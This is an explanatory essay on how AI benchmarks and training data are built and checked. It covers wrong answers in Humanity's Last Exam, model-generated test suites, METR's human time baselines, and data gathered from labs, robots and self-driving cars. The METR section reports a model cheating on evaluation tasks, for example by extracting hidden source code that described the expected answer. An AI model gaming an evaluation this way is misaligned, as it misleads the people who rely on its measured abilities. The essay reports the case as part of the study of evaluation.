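Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions with experts and its own tools. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, although physicists have made only a few atoms of it and it would probably be a solid.

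Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later ran its own check on biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as wrong, so part of the gap between the two checks comes from how much disagreement each one required.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam using outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, with their own experts making the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The repairs fixed small flaws in wording or format as well as wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

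The exam's rules made errors more likely. Its builders accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and reviewers didn't have to verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes. A model nearly always "fails" a question with a wrong official answer, so this filter keeps the bad questions and throws out many of the good ones. Suppose that a share *e* of draft questions have wrong answers, that models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, and that they never happen to give the wrong official answer. The share of errors among the questions that survive is

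*e*/(*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*))

If 5% of the drafts are wrong, the result depends heavily on how good the models are:

| Share of sound drafts that models solve | Errors among the questions kept | Errors if a check first catches four wrong answers in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 21% | 5% |
| 90% | 34% | 10% |
| 99% | 84% | 51% |

The same arithmetic applies to automated researchers. They could write a million draft questions and keep the few thousand that the best model fails, but as models improve, a growing share of those would contain mistakes. Checking would have to improve at the same rate. Models can help with this, because when several of them independently reach the same answer and it differs from the official one, that question is a good one for a person to check first. But if the models share a misunderstanding, their agreement is misleading,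 and the 689 uncertain questions show that experts can't always resolve such doubts either.

### Benchmarks that models write

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model write 154 sets of questions about how models behave, such as whether a model repeats a user's political views back to them. People who checked samples agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. The labels were easy to get right because the researchers chose each label before the model wrote the question. For example, they asked the model for a statement that someone who wants power would agree with, so the statement it wrote already had a label.

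Anthropic has since released tools that run whole conversations. In Petri, released in October 2025, one model plays the user in an invented situation and another scores what the tested model did. Bloom, released that December, also generates the situations from a researcher's description of a behaviour. Anthropic reported that building tests of four behaviours with Bloom took a few days. These tests have no answer key, so their results can be no more reliable than the model that scores them.

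A model that builds programming benchmarks can check its problems by running the code. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) describes a system in which a model uses a sandbox, an isolated place to run programs, to produce difficult coding problems and their tests in several programming languages without human labelling. The system then filters the problems for difficulty and quality. *InfoSynth* (2026) presents a similar generator that starts from existing benchmarks and checks its problems by running code. It also measures how new and varied the problems are without the compute needed to run strong models on them.

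A grading program can run without errors and still grade unfairly. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and working environment for each of 222 tasks and had them write a program that would accept every valid solution and reject the rest. The researchers then tested each program on hidden cases, including unusual but correct solutions and attempts to cheat. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1 on a measure that weights accepting valid work and rejecting invalid work equally. All of them were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. Rejecting correct solutions was also the fault OpenAI's engineers found most often in SWE-bench Verified.

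Many models tested their programs before submitting them, but on solutions they had written themselves under the same mistaken assumptions. Others never confirmed that any correct solution would pass. An automated laboratory can easily require models to check that a correct solution passes. To catch the mistaken assumptions, it needs solutions from someone or something that doesn't share them.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at writing tests. *BenchBench* (Zheng, 2026) had several models design sets of questions and a panel of models answer them. The rank correlation between how well a model designed questions and how well it answered them was only about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sets with more invalid questions were also worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). Niklaus and colleagues similarly found that larger models were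 hardly better at generating pretraining text. A laboratory would have to test how well its models write questions instead of assuming that its best model will write good ones.

Individually valid questions can still make a poor benchmark if they don't represent the work it is supposed to measure. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, say that purely synthetic examples are often unrealistic, repetitive or off the subject, while sets designed with experts are slow and costly to make. In their method, experts describe the purpose, scope and context of the test, and a model then generates the examples. This produced better results than existing methods. Experts are still needed, but the model does most of the writing, so their part is much shorter.

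Builders who lack the relevant knowledge cannot notice these problems. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes developers who make tests in languages they don't speak, either by machine translation or by having a model write questions from Wikipedia. An analysis of errors in Icelandic benchmarks showed clear quality differences between sets made this way and sets that people had written or translated.

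Models can also make benchmarks faster to run. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), an agent gets the results of a compute-intensive benchmark and has to build a small one that uses little compute and ranks models in the same order, including models the agent has not seen. A laboratory that tests a new model every few days could save a lot of computing power this way. But the original benchmark has to exist first, and any errors its faults cause in the ranking will carry over to the small version.

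OpenAI's conclusion from its two audits favours the sceptics. It had found AI agents increasingly useful for checking benchmarks, but it called for experienced software developers to build new ones specifically to test models. It objected to tasks taken automatically from project histories, which programmers had written for one another and not as exam questions. A model that writes tasks from scratch would avoid that problem, and it could produce new private questions faster than they leak into training data.

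### Questions harder than the writer can answer

A common objection to automated benchmarks is that a model can't write questions too hard for it to verify. If that were true in general, automated researchers could measure only abilities their models already have, and people would have to write the benchmarks for the next generation of models.

The objection is sound about verification, but a model can write a question without being able to solve it, as EvoEnv's number puzzles show. Two models can also play each other at a game with fixed rules, which shows which is stronger without an answer key.

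Open problems in mathematics are the clearest case, because nobody knows the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 for interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, or at most about $20,000 in total, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Newer models have come out since, so that score is probably out of date.

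FrontierMath Erdős took little work to build. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and AI translated the other 18. The remaining risk is mistranslation, because Lean can check a proof but can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. If a translation leaves out a condition, an open problem may become easy to settle, and a model would get credit for solving it. Epoch AI notes that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

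Open problems also have drawbacks as benchmarks. A low score doesn't distinguish models that are close to a solution from those that are nowhere near one. Once a model's proof becomes public, later models can learn it, so each success uses up part of the benchmark. The supply of open problems is limited too, though mathematicians and models can pose new ones.

The objection holds for work that is hard to check, such as a legal memo or a research plan. Wang and colleagues found the most faults in medicine, professional work and safety, where scoring relies more on judgement. Automated researchers could write thousands of questions in these fields in a day, but the laboratory would still need people, or results from practice, to find out whether a high score meant anything.

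### How long a benchmark lasts

Benchmarks now reach saturation quickly.

| Benchmark | Best score at first | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 100% on an adapted setup, 79% on the standard one (November 2026) | 8 months |

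ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of small interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, so the test can still distinguish between the leading models on that setup.

FrontierMath Tier 4 was in use for almost a year with errors in 38% of its problems before a corrected version appeared on 12 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version on the day it came out. Part of the rise in scores from 5% came from the corrections, since models can match a wrong answer only by luck. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September, about three months after the corrected version appeared.

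Faster AI progress shortens the useful life of benchmarks further. Davidson expects the pace to double when AI reaches parity with human researchers, so a benchmark that would have lasted eight months would last four. Epoch AI took a month to release a corrected version after announcing the flagged problems, and a month of checking would use up a quarter of those four months. A team could work on several benchmarks at once so that a new one was always ready, but it would have to guess the right difficulty for models that don't exist yet. If it tuned the tasks to today's models and took a year to build them, the newest model might solve most of them when the benchmark came out.

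Generated benchmarks suit this pace much better. CropChat's agents needed 44 hours for 242 tasks, so a laboratory could make a new set like that every month, tuned to its latest model. It could also design tests without a top score, for example by measuring how fast the model's programs run, or how cheaply it can solve a problem that earlier models already solved. Such a test would stay informative for longer, so a laboratory could keep it through several generations of models.

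Replacing benchmarks often makes long-term comparison harder, because a score of 40% on this month's test can't be compared directly with 60% on last month's. The laboratory would have to run old models on each new test, which takes only computing power. Relating the scores to human ability also requires testing people. ARC-AGI-3's first results, for example, were striking mainly because people could solve every environment that the models failed.

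## What still has to be observed in people and in the physical world

Automated researchers could write a test, run models on it and score the answers in an afternoon, but to learn how well people do on it, someone has to recruit people and watch them try. Other data has to come from the physical world. A laboratory has to measure a protein's shape, a robot has to pick up a towel, and a car has to drive down the road.

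Collecting data in parallel saves a great deal of time in some cases and none in others. One rule covers both:

calendar time ≥ setup + (amount needed ÷ collection rate) + time one observation takes

Collecting observations begins with setup, which includes hiring people, buying equipment and getting permission. After that, the wait until the last observation starts depends on how many can start each day. Suppose a developer wants recordings of 10,000 half-hour car repairs and has enough mechanics to start 100 a day. That takes 100 days, or 10 days with ten times as many mechanics. If the developer wants to know how 10,000 patients are doing a year after an operation, collecting the data takes a year even if all of them have the operation on the first day.

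### Timing people on long tasks

A human baseline is a record of how well and how fast people do the tasks in a benchmark. METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon, depends on these records. It is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts a model has a 50% chance of completing.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long tasks take people by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average and are asked to finish each task as quickly as possible, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average.

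METR counts work as one long task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Collecting a human baseline for a month-long task takes at least a month, however many people METR hires.

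They can still work on different tasks at once. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a job advertisement, offered baseliners $100 an hour plus bonuses. At that rate, 50 tasks with three baseliners each would cost:

| Length of each task | Hours of work | Pay before bonuses | Shortest possible wait with 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 1,200 | $120,000 | One day |
| One working week | 6,000 | $600,000 | One week |
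| One working month | 25,000 | $2.5 million | One month |
| One working year | 300,000 | $30 million | One year |

An AI company could easily afford any of these sums. The wait is harder to avoid, and the table's figures hold only if every baseliner finishes. If half of them give up on a year-long task, METR would have to either hire twice as many at the start or wait another year.

### The state of METR's tasks in 2026

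METR has few long tasks and has timed people on even fewer. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer. In a March note, METR (2026) put the upper limit at 30 hours.

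METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Models reached that range in the first half of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol were even less certain. When METR (2026) tested it that June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

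| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, and METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. More human baselines wouldn't have stopped the cheating, but a larger stock of long tasks would have reduced its effect on the measurement.

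### When nobody has finished the task

Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task for faults. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes both the estimates and the baselines. No baseliner completed the contributor's task for HCAST, one of METR's main collections, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours one tester reported.

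The contributor objects that people could drop tasks when they got stuck and that most attempts ended at eight hours, which can make the baseline times too short. Suppose four people would need 5, 7, 12 and 20 hours. The geometric mean is 9.6 hours, but with a cut-off at eight hours only the first two finish, and their mean is 5.9. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because a contractor who is new to a project works more slowly than someone who knows it. Both could be right, since the contributor is comparing the successful baseliners with everyone who tried, and METR is comparing them with professionals in their usual jobs.

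*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong user, tested how much these errors matter. Including failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Rough human times may therefore be good enough to show how fast AI is improving but not how good it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias in the trend, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

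The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody has enough data to know the curve's shape for month-long tasks.

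METR released new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks, but that most of the human completion times for them are estimates. The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

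At this pace, AI would reach month-long tasks in about seven months and year-long tasks in about 20. An organisation that wants measured human baselines for year-long tasks by then has about eight months to write the tasks and find people to do them, because the people will need a year to finish. If AI progressed twice as fast, models would reach year-long tasks in about ten months, before a person who started one today could finish it.

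### Whether an automated laboratory needs baselines

A company can improve its models without knowing how long a person would take, because it can tell whether a new model is better than the old one by running both on the same tasks. METR says about a thousand runs on its suite should take a day, though in practice an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and people have to review suspected cheating. Automated researchers could remove most of that delay.

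Human baselines matter more to people outside the company, such as forecasters, regulators and customers who want to know which work AI can take over. So a shortage of them probably wouldn't slow a software intelligence explosion much, but outsiders would know less about how far it had gone.

Other experiments don't require anyone to finish a long task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which each participant had eight active hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This works because anyone can measure a script's speed at any point, but there is no such measure for a half-finished research project.

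Observing people working without AI is also getting harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its randomised trial of software developers has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work. Others run several agents at once, so the time they spend on a single task is no longer a useful measure. If this continues, the best time to record unaided human work is before automated researchers arrive.

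### A thousand people with cameras

Baseliners do a task to show how hard it is. Companies also want to record people at work so that models can learn to do the same work, and recording is usually easier to do in parallel than baselining. Davidson's plan to record a thousand people in each job, using screen recorders and head cameras, would capture 333 years of work per job in four months.

Money wouldn't be a major obstacle. O*NET lists roughly 1,000 occupations, so the full plan would involve a million people and about 700 million hours. Paying each person an extra $10 an hour to wear the camera would cost $7 billion, about seven times what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on training environments in a year.

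No recording lasts longer than four months. An accountant who wears a camera from May to August won't be recorded closing the year's books. A manager may hire someone in the first week, and the recording ends before anyone knows whether it was a good choice. A thousand recordings would show a thousand such decisions but hardly any of their results. Even an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would have trouble learning good judgement from these recordings, because people learn it partly from seeing how decisions turn out.

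Companies already have some of the missing information in old ledgers, emails and personnel files, which record both decisions and their results. An AI company that could read these records would not have to wait years to see how decisions turned out. It would need permission, however, so most of the delay would come during setup.

### Firms and workers who refuse

Davidson's bigger worry is that firms will refuse to share their data. In the Forethought article, he points out that the most successful way to sell AI to businesses today is to promise never to train on their data. A firm's data is often what makes it hard to copy, and an AI trained on that data could end up working for its competitors.

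He thinks an AI company could offer a high price or an exclusive model, and he finds the second offer more convincing. The price could exceed a firm's expected future profits and might be paid in the AI company's own shares, but some chief executives would refuse because they want to run their own business.

Exclusive deals reduce the amount of data, though. A firm with 20 accountants could supply less than seven years of experience in four months, and would need almost 17 years to supply 333. Davidson accepts that learning would be slower than with pooled data. Seven years of experience might be plenty for the efficient learner he expects, but far too little for a model that learns as today's do.

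Davidson accepts that workers may resist recording their work to train AI that could replace them. This may not matter much in common occupations. The United States has well over a million accountants, for example, and the plan needs a thousand. It could matter a great deal in a job that only a few hundred people do, or where a union negotiates for everyone. Davidson also notes that firms may distrust the AI company's promises and that laws on customer data could get in the way, though he doubts the laws would cause much delay. He argues that firms in competitive industries will find it hard to keep refusing once one of them adopts AI. That argument is much weaker for hospitals, courts and schools, which face less competition.

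Buying demonstrations from individuals avoids some of these negotiations. OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers for demonstrations in Project Mercury, and Davidson notes that data companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed experts. A former banker can show how to build a financial model but can't bring the bank's files or clients, so purchased demonstrations are best for skills that are similar across employers.

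### Forty-seven years of protein structures

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was trained on data that took decades to collect, though it is often cited as an example of how quickly AI can solve a scientific problem. Biologists founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971 with seven structures. It held about 140,000 by April 2018, the training data cut-off for the version of AlphaFold that succeeded in 2020. Each structure came from laboratory work such as growing crystals and firing X-rays at them. The bank's managers have estimated that repeating this work would cost about $100,000 per structure, which comes to about $14 billion.

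Better equipment had sped up the work. By 2018, laboratories were adding about 11,000 structures a year, and at that rate the whole collection would have taken 13 years instead of 47. More laboratories could have shortened this further, since they can usually determine one protein's structure without waiting for another's. But someone would have had to pay for them long before anyone knew that a model like AlphaFold would work.

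The DeepMind team used generated data to improve its network's accuracy. The team trained a first version on measured structures and used it to predict about 350,000 more. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing about three-quarters of its examples from the first network's most confident predictions. But the first network had learned to make useful predictions from the measured structures.

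Simulating the physics directly could not have supplied the data. In 2011 Anton, a supercomputer built for this purpose, simulated the folding of 12 small proteins, none longer than about 80 amino acids, while many proteins have several hundred. Researchers also needed new observations to know that AlphaFold worked. In the 2020 test, entrants predicted structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published.

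### Robots that have to touch things

No institution had spent decades collecting robot demonstrations, so developers started with very little data. For its RT-1 model, released in December 2022, Google had people guide robots through about 130,000 demonstrations of kitchen and office tasks, such as opening drawers and moving cans. This took 13 robots 17 months, or fewer than 30 demonstrations per robot per working day.

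Nearly all of this time depends on the collection rate, because one demonstration takes well under a few minutes. With 1,300 robots, the same work would take about five days. The company would still have to build the robots, find kitchens for them and train people to operate them, so setup would take much longer than collection.

Companies have since begun collecting data much faster. In November 2025, the startup Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recorded object handling and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting the 700,000 hours that Davidson's plan would give for a single job would take about 70 weeks. Pooling data also helps. In 2023, Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration among more than 20 institutions, assembled more than a million recorded robot attempts, mostly by converting existing datasets into a common format.

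Simulation works very well for some skills. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the learned controller worked on a real robot. Simulators model a hard foot on hard ground fairly well, but they are worse at modeling how fingers slip, cloth folds or food squashes.

OpenAI's 2019 robot hand learned to turn a Rubik's cube in simulation, with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, more than any physical hand could have completed. OpenAI varied the friction, weights and other physical properties in the simulation so that the skill would carry over to the real hand. The real hand solved easier scrambles 60% of the time but the hardest ones only 20% of the time, and the engineers could only discover these failures by running it.

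A more capable AI could build better simulators, but it would have to measure real materials to check that the simulators were accurate. One set of measurements can be used for many tasks, so automated researchers might greatly reduce robot data collection without eliminating it.

### Miles on real roads

Developers of self-driving cars have long used both simulation and real-world driving. Google began its project, now Waymo, in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By 2020, its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation, or 750 simulated miles for every real one.

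Simulation let Waymo replay a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes, such as a cyclist turning a second earlier. It also let the company test its software on crashes it would never stage on a road. In a 2021 study, Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes near Phoenix and put its own simulated car into them. The software avoided most of them, but the reconstructions relied on ten years of records from real crashes.

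Simulation can't tell a company how often something will happen that its engineers never thought to simulate. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving it would take to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the car had exactly that death rate, the chance of no deaths in 275 million miles would be about 5%:

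e^(−1.09 × 2.75) ≈ 0.05

A car that drives 275 million miles without a death is probably safer than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, while 2,500 cars would need six months. Evidence about less severe crashes comes sooner because they are more common. By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a driver and reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

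Faster software development makes these measurements harder to use. If a company releases a new driving system every month, it can collect only a month of miles on each version, and it has to judge how much of the evidence from earlier versions still applies. Automated researchers would produce new versions faster, but the cars would not cover miles any faster.

### Laboratories that run themselves

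Robots can also do the observing, and in 2025 and 2026 several teams connected AI to automated laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs laboratories by remote control, reported a project to make proteins more cheaply. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients for producing a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds, the two companies tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%.

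GPT-5 needed three rounds and about two months to beat the best earlier result once it had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers. Each round took nearly three weeks, although one reaction takes only hours. The rest of the time went to tasks such as preparing materials, scheduling machines and fixing problems. People still handled supplies and improved the procedures, and the team showed the gain for only one protein. Better automation could shorten the rounds considerably, but not below the time the reactions take.

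In July 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University reported an automated chemistry system that collects at least ten times as much data in the same time as earlier ones. Earlier systems mixed chemicals, waited for them to react and measured the result before starting again. The new one continuously changes the mixture as it flows through a tube and takes a measurement every half-second, so results arrive faster even though each mixture takes as long to react as before.

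OpenAI reported one of the largest gains in December 2025, saying that GPT-5 had made a standard method of copying DNA into bacteria 79 times as efficient. People carried out the experiments, and the figure measures how many successful copies come from the same amount of DNA, not how much faster the research went.

A fast laboratory also needs a reliable way to read its own results, because here, too, a biased verifier could cause more trouble than slow collection. In 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its automated A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had found no new materials, partly because the software had misread the patterns.

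### AI research and the rest of the economy

AI research needs little of this physical data because its experiments run on the company's own chips. Davidson's case for a fast software intelligence explosion is strongest on this point.

AI research still depends on human judgement. Faisal reports that METR, in its November tests, asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the designs. None was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5's came closest. Collecting such judgements can take experts many hours, but a company can ask its own staff, and each judgement takes hours or days instead of years.

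Wide use of AI, in places such as Reed's chip factory, requires far more observation, and how long that takes depends on the kind of work. Davidson's guess that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion is plausible for office jobs where a mistake shows up the same day. Robots for factories and homes would need many machines in many places, and most of the time would go into setting them up. In medicine and education, results also arrive slowly, so adding patients or pupils makes a study more precise but doesn't make it finish sooner.

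Researchers can sometimes use an earlier measurement as a substitute for a later one. A drug that shrinks a tumour within three months may also help patients live longer, and AI could get better at finding such early signs. But researchers can confirm that a sign predicts survival only if someone has followed earlier patients for long enough. If nobody has done that for a new kind of treatment, a company that wants to know the treatment's effect on five-year survival by the end of 2031 must treat the patients by the end of 2026.

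## How much time the whole process could save

Suppose that the stages of a project follow one another. If stage *i* takes a share *s*ᵢ of the original time and becomes *k*ᵢ times faster, then

new time ÷ old time = *s*₁/*k*₁ + *s*₂/*k*₂ + *s*₃/*k*₃ + …

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Take a project that is 60% labour, 30% compute and 10% waiting. Automated researchers do the labour 30 times faster and plan the experiments well enough to finish the computing 1.5 times faster, but the waiting takes as long as before:

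0.60/30 + 0.30/1.5 + 0.10/1 = 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.32

A ten-month project would then take a little over three months. Even infinitely fast labour would leave 30% of the original time, so going from 30 times faster to infinitely fast would save only about six more days. Halving the waiting would save 15 days.

### Four products

The table applies the same three speedups (30, 1.5 and 1) to four products. The durations and shares are assumptions, though some are based on real projects.

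| Product | Time now | Labour | Compute | Waiting | Time with automated researchers | Share of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased corpus | 14 weeks | 93% | 7% | 0% | 8 days | 8% |
| 240 coding tasks | 14 weeks | 86% | 7% | 7% | 2 weeks | 15% |
| Benchmark with month-long human baselines | 10 months | 65% | 5% | 30% | 3.6 months | 36% |
| Medical dataset with five years of follow-up | 7 years | 13% | 1% | 86% | 6.1 years | 87% |

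The estimate for the corpus is based on an assumed three months of human work and a week of generating and testing text, for a project the size of FinePhrase. Automated researchers would cut this to eight days, more than half of them spent on computing. If the team also had to confirm its recipe in an eight-week training run, about the length of Olmo 3's, the project would shrink from 22 weeks to about six and a half, which is 29% of the original time instead of 8%.

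The coding tasks take 40 hours each, as FrontierCode's did, and 20 programmers share them. Their work takes 12 weeks, plus a week of running models on the tasks and a week in which outside engineers read a sample. A 30-fold speedup of the programmers' work is a modest assumption, since CropChat's agents made 242 tasks in 44 hours, about 46 times faster than 12 weeks, though their tasks may not be as good. The whole process would then take about two weeks, and the engineers' reading would take about half of that. A laboratory could skip this reading and finish in about one week, but in the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers reported more than twice as many lenient tests as the agents did.

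The benchmark involves three months of waiting: one to recruit people, one for them to do the tasks, and one for the replacements of those who gave up. Hiring spare people at the start would save a month, while making the AI faster would save almost no time.

The medical team needs a year to get approval and enrol patients, then another five years to learn how the last patients fared. If hospitals already hold suitable records and permission to use them takes six months, the same dataset would take 18 months today and about seven months with automated researchers. Most of those seven months would be spent waiting for permission.

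The formula is less accurate when stages overlap. A team that spends six months writing tasks can recruit its baseliners during those months and lose no time. Once AI writes the tasks in a week, the team has to wait for recruiting to finish. Faster labour can therefore create waits that the slower schedule didn't have, so the real savings may be smaller than those in the table.

An AI company that wants to speed up its own research mostly needs products like the corpus and the coding tasks. That fits Davidson's guess that data shortages would not double the length of a software intelligence explosion, as long as the computing used to make those products gets faster.

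### Whether compute sets the pace

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine their company had 30 AI copies of each person, each thinking 30 times as fast, and the usual amount of compute for experiments. One thought a large project of theirs would have gone only 1.5 times as fast, and another said 10 times. If labour went 30 times faster and nothing else changed, solving the formula for labour's share gives about 34% of the first person's project and 93% of the second's.

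Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, but they disagreed widely about how far better planning could shorten it. The interviewers asked about four improvements: experiments without bugs, better designs, smaller scales and better priorities. The most pessimistic researcher put the gains at 5%, 10 to 15%, 15 to 20% and 5%, which multiply to a combined factor of 1.4 to 1.5. Another expected factors of at least 2, 2, 10 and 10. The 1.5 in the table is therefore close to the low end of the estimates. With a compute speedup of 10, the corpus would take under four days instead of eight, but the times for the benchmark and the medical dataset would hardly change.

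These are guesses by five people, who the interviewers think expect faster progress than most researchers do. Economists have tried to measure the same thing from company records by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, progress approaches a ceiling however many researchers a company adds. At 0, the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

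Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, based on how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They made one estimate with compute as the input and another with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are comparable in size to the largest training runs.

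| Version of the estimate | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data since 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The two columns differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper over the decade, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

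Neither column is solid, and the data cover only 27 company-years. For the second column, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year, so the second column can't show a company replacing experiments with people. Whitfill and Wu say that their checks on the first column gave qualitatively similar results, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, not above it.

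How much that matters depends on the height of the ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same kind of model and gives labour and compute equal weight at the start. In that case, unlimited labour can raise the pace of progress by at most a factor of

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

An elasticity of 0.7, which economists have estimated for American manufacturing, limits the speed-up to about 5 times. At 0.89 the limit is around 300 times, too high to matter for years, and at 0 there is no speed-up. Whitfill and Wu's estimates are therefore consistent with almost any answer.

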